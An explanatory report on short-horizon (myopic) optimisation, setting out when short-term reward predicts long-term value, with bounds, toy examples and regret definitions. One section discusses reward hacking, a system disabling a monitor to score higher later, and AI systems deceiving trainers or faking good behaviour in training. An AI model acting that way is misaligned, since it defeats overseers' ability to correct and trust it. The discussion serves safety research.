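# Short-horizon optimisation and when short-term feedback predicts long-term value

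## Short-horizon optimisation and the question of guarantees

Short-horizon optimisation, or myopic optimisation, means choosing actions for the reward they bring soon and ignoring whatever comes later. Examples include a shop manager who sets prices by this week's takings and a recommender system that ranks videos by the chance of a click. The subject belongs to decision theory and to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. One appeal of short horizons is that near-term results arrive quickly and planning a few steps ahead takes little computation. Some AI safety researchers also want systems that have nothing to gain from arranging the far future. But the best action for this week can be a bad one for the year. People would like a guarantee that the short-sighted choice loses little under stated conditions, but this is hard to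 get without assuming something about the world.

### Terms, and two rules for choosing

An agent sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a number called the reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for each history. In many problems, a shorter description called the state contains everything in the history that is relevant to what comes next, so the policy needs only the state.

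Long-term value is the total or average reward over the whole period that matters. If that period has $T$ steps, and $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the full-horizon rule picks the policy with the highest expected sum:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay. At $\gamma=1$ all steps count equally. The greedy rule drops everything after the present step:

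$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a}\ r(s_t,a)$$

The horizon $H$ is the number of steps whose rewards the optimiser counts when it chooses. The greedy rule has $H=1$, and the full-horizon rule has $H=T$. Short-horizon optimisation covers any $H$ much smaller than $T$.

A small discount factor and a small $H$ both produce short-sightedness. They agree at the extreme, since $\gamma=0$ gives the greedy rule, but differ in between. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on a training method of that name, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) note that discounting reduces the influence of future rewards smoothly, while a cut-off guarantees that rewards past it have no influence. When $\gamma>0$, a large enough reward can still change the choice, however distant it is.

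### A machine that needs servicing

In an example made up for this report, a machine earns 1 on any day it runs if someone serviced it within the previous four days, and 0.2 otherwise. It earns nothing on a service day. Each morning an optimiser chooses between running the machine and servicing it.

Suppose the machine was last serviced long ago. A one-step optimiser compares 0.2 for running it with 0 for servicing it, so it runs the machine. The comparison is the same every day after that, so it runs the machine for ever and averages 0.2 a day.

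A two-step optimiser compares two-day plans, carries out the first day of the best one, and plans again the next morning. Its totals look like this (servicing on both days earns 0 and never wins):

| Days since last service | Run, run | Run, service | Service, run | Action today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Run |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | Run |
| 5 or more | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | Service |

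So it services every fifth day and averages 0.8. No schedule does better. Servicing sooner gives up a day that would have earned 1, and running one more day before the service lowers the average to 4.2/6, or 0.7. One extra day of foresight recovers the whole loss. Although a service brings four days of benefit and the optimiser counts only one of them, the 1 earned on that day already exceeds the 0.2 given up by servicing. An optimiser with an unlimited horizon that discounts future earnings also services the neglected machine once $\gamma$ exceeds roughly 0.2, the point at which tomorrow's 1 is worth about as much as today's 0.2.

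Looking further ahead can make an optimiser do worse. On the fourth day after a service, a three-step optimiser finds that "run, service, run" and "service, run, run" both total 2. If it breaks the tie by servicing at once, it settles into a four-day cycle that averages 0.75. Any discounting would break the tie the right way, but Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step example that doesn't depend on a tie, in which a single early choice fixes the path. A one-step optimiser takes the upper path and collects 91, the highest possible total, while a two-step optimiser takes the lower path and ends with −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower would produce this result (these numbers are this report's own, chosen to match the totals). The one-step optimiser does better by luck, because the path with the higher first reward also has the higher total, whereas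 the first two rewards together favour the worse path.

The optimiser incurs these losses even though it knows exactly how the machine behaves, because it gives too little weight to the relevant part of the future. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a simulated agent that knew its environment. At each step the agent could take a reward of 4 or pursue a six-step sequence that gave no reward until a final 1,000. Over 200 steps, the short-sighted policy earned 792 and the far-sighted one 33,000. The agent followed the short-sighted policy at discount factors up to 0.4 and the far-sighted one from 0.6 upwards. At 0.5 it wavered between them, which the paper says was probably because its approximate search could not reliably separate two nearly equal values.

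### Two readings of a finite horizon

The two-step optimiser above replans every morning, but "a horizon of two" does not necessarily mean that it should. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, distinguish two meanings of a horizon $H$. If $H$ is the length of an episode, the problem ends after $H$ steps, and the optimiser's action in a given state may depend on how many steps remain. If $H$ is a planning depth, the task continues, and at every step the optimiser takes the first action of the best $H$-step plan, then makes a new $H$-step plan.

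Their example has a start state in which staying gives a reward of 1 each time, while going gives a larger immediate reward but brings the long-run average down to zero. With episodes of length $H$, the best policy stays until the final step and then goes. With replanning and any $H$ above 1, the optimiser stays for ever, because each new plan leaves going until the last step, which it never reaches. At $H=1$ both readings give the same result, and the optimiser goes immediately.

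The ranking is different for the machine. Suppose two-day episodes follow one another and the machine's condition carries over between them. Starting from neglect, the optimiser services the machine on the first day and runs it for the next five, earning 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, and then the pattern repeats. The average is 0.7 instead of 0.8 because the service lapses with only one day of the episode left, too late for a new service to raise earnings within that episode. A bound proved for a replanning optimiser therefore need not hold for one that works in episodes, even with the same $H$ and the same environment.

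### The performance guarantee

A performance guarantee limits what short-sightedness costs. For an environment $\mu$, let $V^*_\mu$ be the best attainable average reward and $V^H_\mu$ the average that an $H$-step optimiser attains. The guarantee is

$$V^*_\mu - V^H_\mu \le \varepsilon$$

for some tolerance $\varepsilon$ fixed in advance. For the machine and the two-step replanner it holds with $\varepsilon=0$. For the one-step optimiser on the neglected machine, no tolerance below 0.6 will do.

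No finite $H$ satisfies the inequality in every environment it has to cover. The proof is again the text's own. For any $H$, consider an environment where the reward is 0 by default, but one action gives a reward of $-0.01$ once and then, starting $H$ steps later, a reward of 1 at every step forever. The $H$-step optimiser counts only the $-0.01$, so it never takes the action and averages 0 when it could have averaged 1. Raising $H$ does not help, since the same construction works for the new value.

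A guarantee must therefore leave some environments out or give them less weight. One way to leave them out is to assume that effects are short-lived, meaning that an action changes rewards for at most $m$ steps, counting the step on which the agent takes it. To give them less weight one needs a prior over environments, a probability distribution over which environment the agent is in, held before any data. If the prior assigns weight $w(\mu)$ to each environment, the guarantee becomes a limit on the expected loss:

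$$\sum_\mu w(\mu)\left(V^*_\mu - V^H_\mu\right) \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose an owner has lost the machine's manual and gives probability $p$ to the machine described above and the remaining probability to one that earns 0.2 whenever it runs, serviced or not. The one-step optimiser loses 0.6 a day if servicing matters and nothing if it doesn't, because running every day is then the best policy. Its expected daily loss is therefore $0.6p$, which is 0.03 at $p=0.05$ and 0.3 at $p=0.5$. Many owners would accept the smaller loss, but it is smaller only because of the prior, since the policy and the machine are the same in both cases. Someone who doubts the prior has no reason to accept the guarantee. Farquhar and colleagues find the same dependence when they try to make their own arguments precise. They write that even a claim as mild as "less myopic optimisation earns more reward" requires strong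 assumptions about the distribution of environments the agent might meet.

### The safety guarantee

Some researchers want short horizons for another reason, which is that they worry about reward hacking, where an AI system earns high reward through behaviour its designer did not want. They worry most about hacks that take several steps to set up, so they want a guarantee that the optimiser has no incentive to set up distant outcomes.

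Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this for their one-step method. They draw the agent's decision as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. They then apply a criterion from earlier work, under which the agent has an incentive to control a quantity exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward it optimises. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later state lies on such a path. The one-step method optimises only the present reward, so every relevant path ends at the present step and the agent has no incentive to control later states. The proof needs no assumption about how long effects last, only that the present reward does not depend on later states.

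Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes myopic training as making no updates on outcomes beyond a limited horizon, and acknowledges that this reduces performance. The machine example shows why. The one-step optimiser has no incentive to alter tomorrow's condition, so it gets only a quarter of the attainable value. The two-step optimiser does well because it acts today to change what it can score tomorrow. That foresight is harmless in a workshop but dangerous in a system that could switch off a monitor today to score higher tomorrow.

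*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay co-written by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, gives a toy case in which the two standards disagree. An agent can press a button that gives it a reward of +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. Each press lowers total reward by 9, but the essay still favours agents that reliably press. An agent that doesn't press gives up reward now for more reward later, and according to the essay, an AI system that deceives its trainers would be making the same kind of trade.

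An assumption that supports one guarantee may therefore do little to support the other. If effects are short-lived, a short horizon may lose little long-term value, and there are no distant rewards to arrange. But people who ask for a safety guarantee are concerned about AI systems that can arrange distant outcomes, and a guarantee that assumes this is impossible does not protect them. Conversely, the condition behind the incentive proof holds for the one-step optimiser on the neglected machine, yet the machine's owner still loses 0.6 each day.

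The safety guarantee is also narrower than its name suggests. An optimiser with no incentive to bring about a distant outcome may bring it about anyway. Carroll and colleagues describe, for example, a recommender that looks one step ahead and serves clickbait because it earns immediate reward. Users then grow disillusioned, and later rewards fall. The proof also concerns the training objective, which may not match what the trained system pursues. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, points out that rewarding only short-term results in training can still create a model that optimises over a much longer period.

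### Four positions

Optimising over a short horizon loses little only under certain assumptions about the environment, and people disagree about whether those assumptions are justified. One view is that effects usually fade within a few steps, so it is reasonable to adopt a prior that they are short-lived and base a performance guarantee on it. Opponents reply that this prior is unjustified because the actions that matter most may be the ones with lasting effects. A third view keeps the horizon short but includes long-term value in the reward. An evaluator forecasts how useful each action will be later and rewards it now, an arrangement known as approval reward. A fourth view treats the question as empirical and uses past records to estimate how well a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome, predicts the outcome people care about.

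## Priors on which actions have short-lived effects

Most of what a person does on an ordinary day makes no visible difference a year later. People who favour short horizons generalise from this to a prior that actions have short-lived effects. Proving a guarantee requires an exact statement of this prior, and the most obvious version is too weak.

### Recent outcomes and old actions

Requiring each reward to depend only on recent outcomes does not guarantee that actions have short-lived effects. Nearly every problem in reinforcement learning meets this condition. In the field's standard model, the Markov decision process, the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action, even when an action has consequences that last forever.

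Suppose the owner of a machine chooses an oil on day 1. The machine earns 0.9 that day with good oil and 1 with cheap oil. On each later day it earns 1 if it is running and 0 if it isn't. The cheap oil slowly wears the machine out, and it breaks permanently on day 100. Over 1,000 days, the machine earns 999.9 with the good oil and 99 with the cheap oil, but an optimiser that maximises total reward over fewer than 100 days picks the cheap oil. Each day's reward depends only on that day's choice and whether the machine is running, but the choice on day 1 still affects the reward on day 100 because the machine's state carries the wear forward from one day to the next.

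What a guarantee needs is a condition on actions, which is that their effects are short-lived. If effects last at most $m$ steps, two courses of action that agree on the last $m$ actions up to step $t$ earn the same reward at step $t$:

$$(a_{t-m+1},\dots,a_t)=(a'_{t-m+1},\dots,a'_t)\ \Rightarrow\ r_t=r'_t$$

The cheap oil violates this for every $m$, because two owners whose choices differ only on day 1 earn different amounts every day from day 100 onward.

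### What whole plans can lose

If actions have only short-lived effects, we can bound how much reward a short-horizon optimiser loses compared with the best policy for the entire period (the derivation is this report's own). Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the optimiser knows its environment, which is deterministic for simplicity. The optimiser plans $H$ steps, carries out the whole plan, then plans the next $H$ steps, and so on.

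At the start of a block of $H$ steps, the optimiser may be worse placed than the rival because of what it did earlier. But it could copy the rival's actions throughout the block. From the $m$-th step of the block onwards it would share the rival's last $m$ actions, and so it would earn the same rewards. Only the first $m-1$ rewards of the block depend on anything done before it, and on each of those the copy falls short by at most 1. The optimiser picks the best plan for the block, so it does at least as well as the copy. It therefore loses at most $m-1$ per block:

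$$V^*-V^H\le\frac{m-1}{H}$$

With $m=5$ and $H=100$, the loss is at most 0.04 per step. For a one-step optimiser the bound is $m-1$, which is informative only when $m=1$, meaning that an action affects only its own reward. An effect is therefore short-lived only if it is short compared with the horizon. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. For the serviced machine in the opening section, $m=5$, so the bound for two-day plans is an uninformative 2, but the actual loss was 0.1.

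The argument also covers chance events, provided the optimiser observes the same ones whichever action it takes. If some actions reveal more than others, an action can have lasting value because of what the optimiser learns from it, even if the action doesn't itself change any later reward.

Few real effects stop dead after $m$ steps. Let $d(j)$ be the most by which a reward can differ between two courses of action that share their last $j$ actions. At the $j$-th step of a block, the copy shares at least $j$ actions with the rival, so

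$$V^*-V^H\le\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}d(j)$$

Setting $d(j)$ to 1 below $m$ and to 0 from $m$ onwards recovers the first bound. If the influence of old actions shrinks by a tenth at every step, so that $d(j)=0.9^j$, the sum stays below 9 and the loss at $H=100$ is at most 0.09. The bound is also small when influence fades much more slowly. With $d(j)=1/j$, it is about 0.05 at $H=100$. A long enough horizon brings the bound below any tolerance as long as $d(j)$ goes to zero, but if $d(j)$ levels off at 0.3, no horizon can bring the bound below 0.3.

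### Replanning at every step

The bound applies to an optimiser that finishes each plan before making another. Replanning at every step sometimes does much worse, even though the optimiser then always looks $H$ steps ahead, instead of only one or two near the end of a block.

In an environment with two actions, "collect" and "wait", collecting gives a reward of 1 after a wait, and waiting gives 0.01 after a wait. Both give 0 after a collect. Each reward depends on the last two actions, so $m=2$. The best policy alternates between the two actions and averages 0.5 per step. An optimiser with $H=2$ that replans at every step, starting just after a wait, can get 1 over two steps by collecting immediately, since the next reward must then be 0, or 1.01 by waiting and then collecting. It therefore waits, faces the same choice at the next step, and waits again. It never collects, so it averages 0.01.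 An optimiser that carries out each two-step plan in full before replanning waits, collects, and repeats, averaging 0.5.

This is the same endless postponement as in Carroll and colleagues' example, where it happened to help because the replanner kept putting off a harmful action.

Lengthening the horizon to 3 cures this particular case, but a third action is enough to build one where no even horizon works, however long. The rewards depend on the previous action like this:

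| Action now | After "wait" | After "collect" | After "prepare" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Collect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prepare | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The best cycle alternates "collect" and "prepare" and averages 0.55. Suppose the optimiser has just waited. If $H$ is even, it can collect the same number of times whether it starts the cycle now or one step later. Starting now means the plan ends with a "prepare" worth 0.1, while starting later means it begins with a "wait" worth 0.15. Waiting is therefore better by 0.05 at every even $H$, so the optimiser chooses to wait each time it replans and averages 0.15 forever. If $H$ is odd, it starts the cycle immediately. Assuming only that effects are short-lived, therefore, no bound on the loss from replanning that shrinks with $H$ can hold at every horizon.

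*Using Predictions in Online Optimization*, by Chen, Comden and colleagues, compares two ways to plan when predictions are noisy and changing course carries a penalty. One replans at every step, which engineers call receding horizon control, and the other averages several fixed-length plans. The paper also proposes a family of methods that includes both. Averaging has better worst-case performance, but replanning does better in many realistic settings. An optimiser that replans may therefore do well in practice, but someone who wants to prove a bound from short-lived effects should have it finish its plans, or add a further assumption that rules out endless postponement.

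### A distribution over memory lengths

Nobody is likely to know $m$ for a new environment. A prior can express this by treating the memory length as a random quantity $M$, the number of steps for which actions matter. The loss in an environment of memory length $M$ is at most $(M-1)/H$, and never more than 1, so the expected loss is at most

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(1,\frac{M-1}{H}\right)\right]=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}P(M>j)$$

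The right-hand side is the fading bound with $d(j)$ replaced by the probability that effects last more than $j$ steps. Uncertainty about how long effects last therefore weakens the bound as much as effects that are known to fade gradually.

Suppose the prior has a heavy tail, with $P(M>m)=m^{-1/2}$. One environment in ten then has effects that last more than 100 steps, and one in a hundred has effects that last more than 10,000. The average memory length is infinite, but the bound on the expected loss still falls roughly as $2/\sqrt{H}$, from about 0.2 at $H=100$ to 0.02 at $H=10{,}000$. Reducing it tenfold therefore requires a horizon 100 times longer. The prior is attractive mainly because it assumes only that lasting effects become rarer as their duration grows, not that they never occur. However, if it gives permanent effects probability $q$, the bound stays above $q$ at every horizon.

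The calculation still assumes that the optimiser knows which environment it is in when it plans. The prior represents the uncertainty of whoever has to decide beforehand whether to rely on the short horizon.

No author appears to have stated and defended a complete prior of this kind. Philosophers have argued that effects fade, and learning theorists have assumed it under other names. The memory-length distribution and the bounds above are this report's own way of combining that work and applying it to a short-horizon optimiser.

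### Reasons to think effects fade

Early in the twentieth century, G. E. Moore suggested that, after enough time, an action's effects remain only as "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". He needed this claim because consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its results, seems unworkable if any act might have enormous results centuries later.

The philosopher James Lenman argued that acts do have long-lasting effects. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Acts that affect who has children with whom change which people exist, and those people in turn change who exists in the next generation, so the differences multiply. In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* (2020), the philosopher Derek Shiller accepts that different people will exist. But he argues that if genuinely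 chancy events are common, our acts don't noticeably change the probabilities of different broad social and moral outcomes.

He treats the possible futures as a population. An act closes off some of them and leaves others open. If enough remain open, and they are in effect a random sample, they resemble the whole population as a large opinion poll resembles the electorate. The alternative act leaves open another large sample of the same population, so the two samples resemble each other.

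On generous assumptions, Shiller estimates the number of sociologically distinct futures over the next 10,000 years at a 1 followed by 100 billion zeros. If each of seven billion people shuffled one deck of cards, the number of possible combined orderings would be a 1 followed by about 469 billion zeros. If each combined ordering leads to a different future, there are far more futures than sociologically distinct kinds of future, so most orderings must lead to histories that differ only in detail.

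The harder premise is that an act in effect picks its futures at random. Shiller defends it by arguing that an act works through coincidences with everything else going on at the time, and that each later event in the chain can redirect history as much as the act itself. He illustrates the second point with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails just as often. Whenever a coin lands against its bias, he switches to the other. After 100 tosses, the result matches the first coin's bias only a little under 51% of the time.

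That example fits the fading bound exactly. Shiller measures influence by the "probability shift", which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The shift between the two starting coins is $0.96^j$ at toss $j$, or about 0.017 by toss 100. (His figure of below 0.01 is how far the last toss is from an even chance with either starting coin.) With $d(j)=0.96^j$, the loss is at most about 0.24 at $H=100$ and 0.024 at $H=1{,}000$.

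The essay *The Telephone Theorem* reaches a compatible conclusion from physics. Physical influence is local, so information about an event reaches a distant place or time only through many intermediate stages, as in the children's game of telephone. According to *The Telephone Theorem*, over a long enough chain, noise destroys all information except what deterministic constraints carry. The broken machine is a simple case of such a constraint, since a machine that is broken today is certain to be broken tomorrow, and so the effect of the oil does not fade from day to day.

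Both arguments leave an exception. Shiller argues that the effects of routine acts fade, but grants that some special acts have lasting effects. This matters for the bound because $d(j)$ is a worst case over every action open to the optimiser, so one action with lasting effects is enough to keep it high. His argument is good support for a prior on typical actions, but to support the guarantee it would also have to cover the unusual actions that an optimiser might seek out.

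### Episodes, mixing and ergodicity

Learning theorists seldom speak of short-lived effects. They make related assumptions under other names, which differ in how much they promise.

The simplest prior is that time is divided into episodes, such as single games of chess, and everything resets after each one. No action affects rewards beyond the end of its episode. An optimiser that plans whole episodes loses nothing, and one whose plans don't line up with the episodes loses at most $(L-1)/H$, where $L$ is the episode's length.

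Mixing is the probabilistic form of fading. An environment mixes if its state probabilities depend less and less on where it started, and the mixing time is roughly how long this takes. Suppose the state probabilities from two starting states differ by at most $d(j)$, measured as a probability shift, after the same $j$ actions. Then expected rewards between 0 and 1 also differ by at most $d(j)$. Textbook mixing times usually describe one fixed policy, but the bound requires the influence of the past to fade under any actions the rival might take.

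Ergodicity means, loosely, that the environment keeps returning to the same states. It doesn't require an action's effects to fade. For example, if a reward alternates between 0 and 1, an action that makes it skip one value changes every later reward. The environment still visits both states, though, and the total reward never shifts by more than 1, so an optimiser that ignores the effect loses little.

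A bound based on recovery captures this better. Suppose the optimiser can always reach the state the best policy would have been in within $D$ steps. At the start of each block of $H$ steps, it could go to that state and then follow the best policy, at most $D$ steps late. It therefore loses at most $D$ per block, or $D/H$ per step. If the owner who bought cheap oil can install a new machine in three days, 50-day plans lose at most 0.06 per day, even though the old machine would have stayed broken forever if the owner hadn't replaced it.

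| Assumption | What happens to effects | Loss per step with whole $H$-step plans |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | They end at a known boundary | None, if plans match the episodes |
| Short-lived effects | They end after $m$ steps | At most $(m-1)/H$ |
| Mixing | They shrink to $d(j)$ after $j$ shared actions | At most the average of $d(1),\dots,d(H)$ |
| Recovery | They may last, but $D$ steps undo them | At most $D/H$ |
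| Ergodicity alone | They may last, but states recur eventually | Falls with $H$, at an unknown rate |

The last row is the weakest because "eventually" sets no time limit. In an ergodic environment with finitely many states, some $D$ exists, but it could be a million steps.

Ergodicity does support a result that starts from a prior. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, considers a finite or countable collection of ergodic Markov decision processes and gives each one a weight. A policy that maximises expected reward under the weighted mixture is self-optimising, which means that its value approaches the best attainable in whichever of those environments is the real one. Because this holds in the limit as the policy's horizon grows without end, the result supports long-horizon optimisation in ergodic environments but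 does not justify any fixed short horizon.

### Learning to act without a model

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, gives a different reason to take these assumptions seriously. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, he argues that a learner without a model of its environment needs one of them. Credit assignment is the task of turning feedback into a better strategy. If the decisive action comes at step 12 and the payoff arrives at step 32, the payoff doesn't show which of the earlier actions produced it.

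A learner with a model can solve this by tracing how an action led to a result, as a company with falling profits can investigate whether sales or production costs are to blame. Demski argues that the many reinforcement learning methods said to work without a model get their information about the environment in another form. Many of them run each policy repeatedly in a simulator, which he calls "100% cheating" because the simulator is a good model. Many also divide experience into episodes and credit each episode's rewards to the policy in use at the time, but an animal in the wild has no such boundaries.

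Learning from feedback is easier in prediction than in action. A learner that predicts the next observation soon sees the right answer and can move towards it, while one that acts sees only the reward for what it did and never what another action would have earned.

His main example is a method from Glasmachers and Schmidhuber's *Optimal Direct Policy Search*. The method searches through all computable policies without modelling anything. In each round it runs more candidate programs than in the last, gives each one more computing time, and averages its score over more trials. It then uses the best one for a stretch that grows fast enough to take up nearly all of the trials in the long run. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber prove that the average score converges to the best that any computable policy can achieve. They also tested the method on a maze of 49 states in which the agent sees one bit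 at a time and its moves go the wrong way 30% of the time. The search could first find the best policy in round 13, and performance stabilised after about round 20.

Glasmachers and Schmidhuber assume that every trial ends and the next begins from a fresh start, and that the mean and variance of trial length are bounded whatever the policy. They equate this with the usual assumption of ergodicity. In their method, the number of trials per policy grows, while the environment and the policy determine how long each trial lasts. Demski's reading is not quite accurate. He describes the method as cutting experience into longer and longer episodes, which become less dependent on each other because the environment is ergodic and the effects of the agent's actions eventually fade. The correction strengthens his argument, since real resets are a stronger assumption than the one he attributed to the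 method.

Without priors on which actions have short-lived effects, a learner can misjudge policies, as the cheap-oil example shows. Suppose it tries a cheap-oil policy for the first 99 days and a good-oil policy for the next 99, on the same machine. The first policy scores nearly perfectly. The machine then breaks on the first day of the second policy, which scores 0. The learner concludes that cheap oil is better, and more trials on the same machine won't correct it. If effects last at most $m$ steps and a trial lasts $L$ steps, earlier policies can distort a trial's average by at most $(m-1)/L$, which is the block bound in another setting.

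Demski finds partial exceptions. An earlier method of Schmidhuber's lets the learner choose when to evaluate itself, and undoes recent changes to its strategy if rewards since those changes have fallen below the lifetime average. It needs neither episodes nor ergodicity, but it fails if the reward drifts steadily downwards, because every recent change then looks like a mistake. Actor-critic methods train one component to predict future reward and use its predictions to judge actions. They don't need episodes either, though Demski counts the predictor as a kind of model.

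The hardest case for Demski is the policy gradient, a method that credits each reward to all the actions before it and relies on the errors cancelling out over time. Commenters correctly told him that the method doesn't need episodes. Baxter and Bartlett, in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, estimate the gradient from one unbroken run. Demski tentatively answers that the errors cancel only if the learner repeatedly encounters the same situations, and that the method therefore still depends on ergodicity.

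He extends the idea in *Partial Agency*, where he calls learning "basically episodic". He sees ergodicity and discounting as soft episode boundaries. With ergodicity, the learner gets to try again, and with discounting, the far future counts for so little that it might as well be another episode. He suggests that we should therefore expect any kind of learning to be short-sighted to some extent.

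If Demski is right, people who train a system by trial and error alone already assume something close to short-lived or recoverable effects, so they have little basis for objecting when a defender of short horizons assumes the same. But an assumption isn't more likely to be true because a method needs it. Demski doubts that this one holds where it would matter. He allows that the real world may be ergodic, but in *The Credit Assignment Problem* he puts its mixing time beyond the heat death of the universe. A learner that can't wait that long has to build a model, and a guarantee then depends on whether it can learn the model without doing lasting damage.

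## Guarantees when the environment must be learned

The bounds for short-lived effects assume that the optimiser knows its environment. If it doesn't, choosing greedily can make it lose reward forever, even when $m=1$ and each action affects only its own reward. In an example constructed for this report, an optimiser faces a slot machine with two arms. Arm A always pays 0.5. Arm B either always pays 0.9 or always pays 0, with equal probability, and only pulling it reveals which.

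Arm B's average reward is 0.45, so a greedy optimiser pulls A. Pulling A teaches it nothing about B, so it keeps pulling A and averages 0.5. An optimiser that tries B once can then keep whichever arm gives the higher reward. Its long-run average is 0.9 if B is the good kind and 0.5 if it isn't, or 0.7 over the two cases. Pulling B permanently changes what the optimiser knows, although it leaves both arms' later rewards unchanged.

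A two-step optimiser that accounts for what it will learn already tries B, since B followed by the better arm is worth 0.45 + 0.7 = 1.15, while A twice is worth 1. If B is less likely to be good, the optimiser needs a longer horizon. When B is good with probability $p$, trying it lowers expected reward by $0.5-0.9p$ now and raises it by $0.4p$ at each later step. At $p=0.01$ the total gain exceeds the initial loss only after 123 further steps, so an optimiser with a horizon below 124 never tries B.

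An $H$-step optimiser skips the trial only when $p$ is below $0.5/(0.4H+0.5)$, which keeps its expected loss under $0.5/H$ per step. This loss matters little to someone who trusts the prior. But if B is good, an optimiser that skips the trial loses 0.4 at every step, however small $p$ was. People who distrust the prior therefore want a guarantee for each environment separately.

### Two definitions of regret

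Researchers in online learning, the branch of learning theory that studies such problems, try to avoid assumptions about probabilities. They suppose that an adversary sets the rewards, possibly knowing how the learner works. The adversary could make every reward zero, so no learner can guarantee a high total. Researchers therefore measure regret, the gap between the learner's total reward and the total that the best strategy in a stated comparison class would have earned. The simplest class contains the strategies that repeat one action at every step.

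If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, the loss per step relative to the best rival goes to zero. For example, a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 after a million steps, or 0.001 per step. In the two-arm example, a learner that tries B once has a regret of at most 0.5 in total, whichever kind B is.

When past actions affect present rewards, "what the rival would have earned" has two possible meanings. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, set them apart. Let $r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward at step $t$ after the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be the comparison class, a set of action sequences. Turned from losses into rewards, their formula for standard regret is

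$$\max_{(y_1,\dots,y_T)\in\mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(r_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},y_t)-r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\Big)\right]$$

and their formula for policy regret is

$$\max_{(y_1,\dots,y_T)\in\mathcal{C}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(y_1,\dots,y_t)-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right]$$

The expectation is over the learner's own random choices. In standard regret, the rival's reward at step $t$ is what its action would earn if the learner had taken all the earlier actions. In policy regret, it is what the rival would earn if it had acted from the start. The two are equal when $m=1$.

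Once $m=2$, standard regret can be zero while policy regret is large. Suppose a farmer's field yields 1 when he sows it densely and 0.9 when he sows it sparsely, but yields nothing in the season after a dense sowing, however he sows it. If he sows densely every season, he gets 1 in the first season and 0 in every later one. His standard regret is zero, because sparse sowing would also have yielded nothing after a dense sowing. His policy regret over 100 seasons is 89, because sowing sparsely throughout would have yielded 90.

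Arora and colleagues warn that a learner can achieve low standard regret by making every alternative look bad. This also makes published bounds easy to misread. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir point out in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* that several papers prove a regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ against adversaries that react to the learner, but use the standard definition of regret. Limiting long-term loss requires using policy regret instead.

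### Unbounded memory

No learner can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. Arora and colleagues prove this by showing that one bad first action can be enough. Their adversary sets the rewards based on $y$, the first action the learner is most likely to take. Every action earns 1 on the first step. After that, every action earns 0 if the learner began with $y$ and 1 if it didn't.

With $k$ actions available, the learner starts with $y$ with probability at least $1/k$, so its expected policy regret is at least $(T-1)/k$. Learning cannot prevent this, because the learner must choose its first action before it has observed anything. Its standard regret is zero because all actions earn the same reward at each step. The adversary has in effect created a trap, a state of low reward that the learner cannot leave through any later action.

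Particular learners can also fail in less drastic environments. EXP3, a widely used method, keeps a probability for each action and shifts probability towards the actions that seem to give higher rewards. An adversary can run the same calculation and assign each action a loss equal to its current probability. Arora and colleagues report that EXP3 then drifts towards equal probabilities and keeps losing at every step, while a learner that always took one action would lose very little in the long run. The adversary's copy of EXP3 would shift probability away from that action, so the loss for taking it would shrink.

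### Repeating each action in batches

If effects are short-lived, Arora and colleagues can convert an ordinary learner into one with low policy regret. They start from a learner whose standard regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, and choose a batch length $\tau$ of at least $m$. The converted learner works as follows:

1. Divide the $T$ steps into batches of $\tau$ steps.
2. At the start of each batch, ask the original learner for one action.
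3. Take that action at every step of the batch.
4. At the end, tell the original learner only the batch's average reward, and let it update once.

As with whole plans, earlier actions can distort only the first $m-1$ rewards of a batch. The rest are exactly what a rival that always took the same action would earn. The policy regret against the best single action is therefore at most

$$\tau R\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{T(m-1)}{\tau}+\tau$$

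where the first term is the original learner's regret over $T/\tau$ rounds, each worth $\tau$ steps, the second is the distortion at the start of each batch, and the third covers an incomplete batch at the end. (Arora and colleagues leave the present action out of their $m$, so their figure is one lower.)

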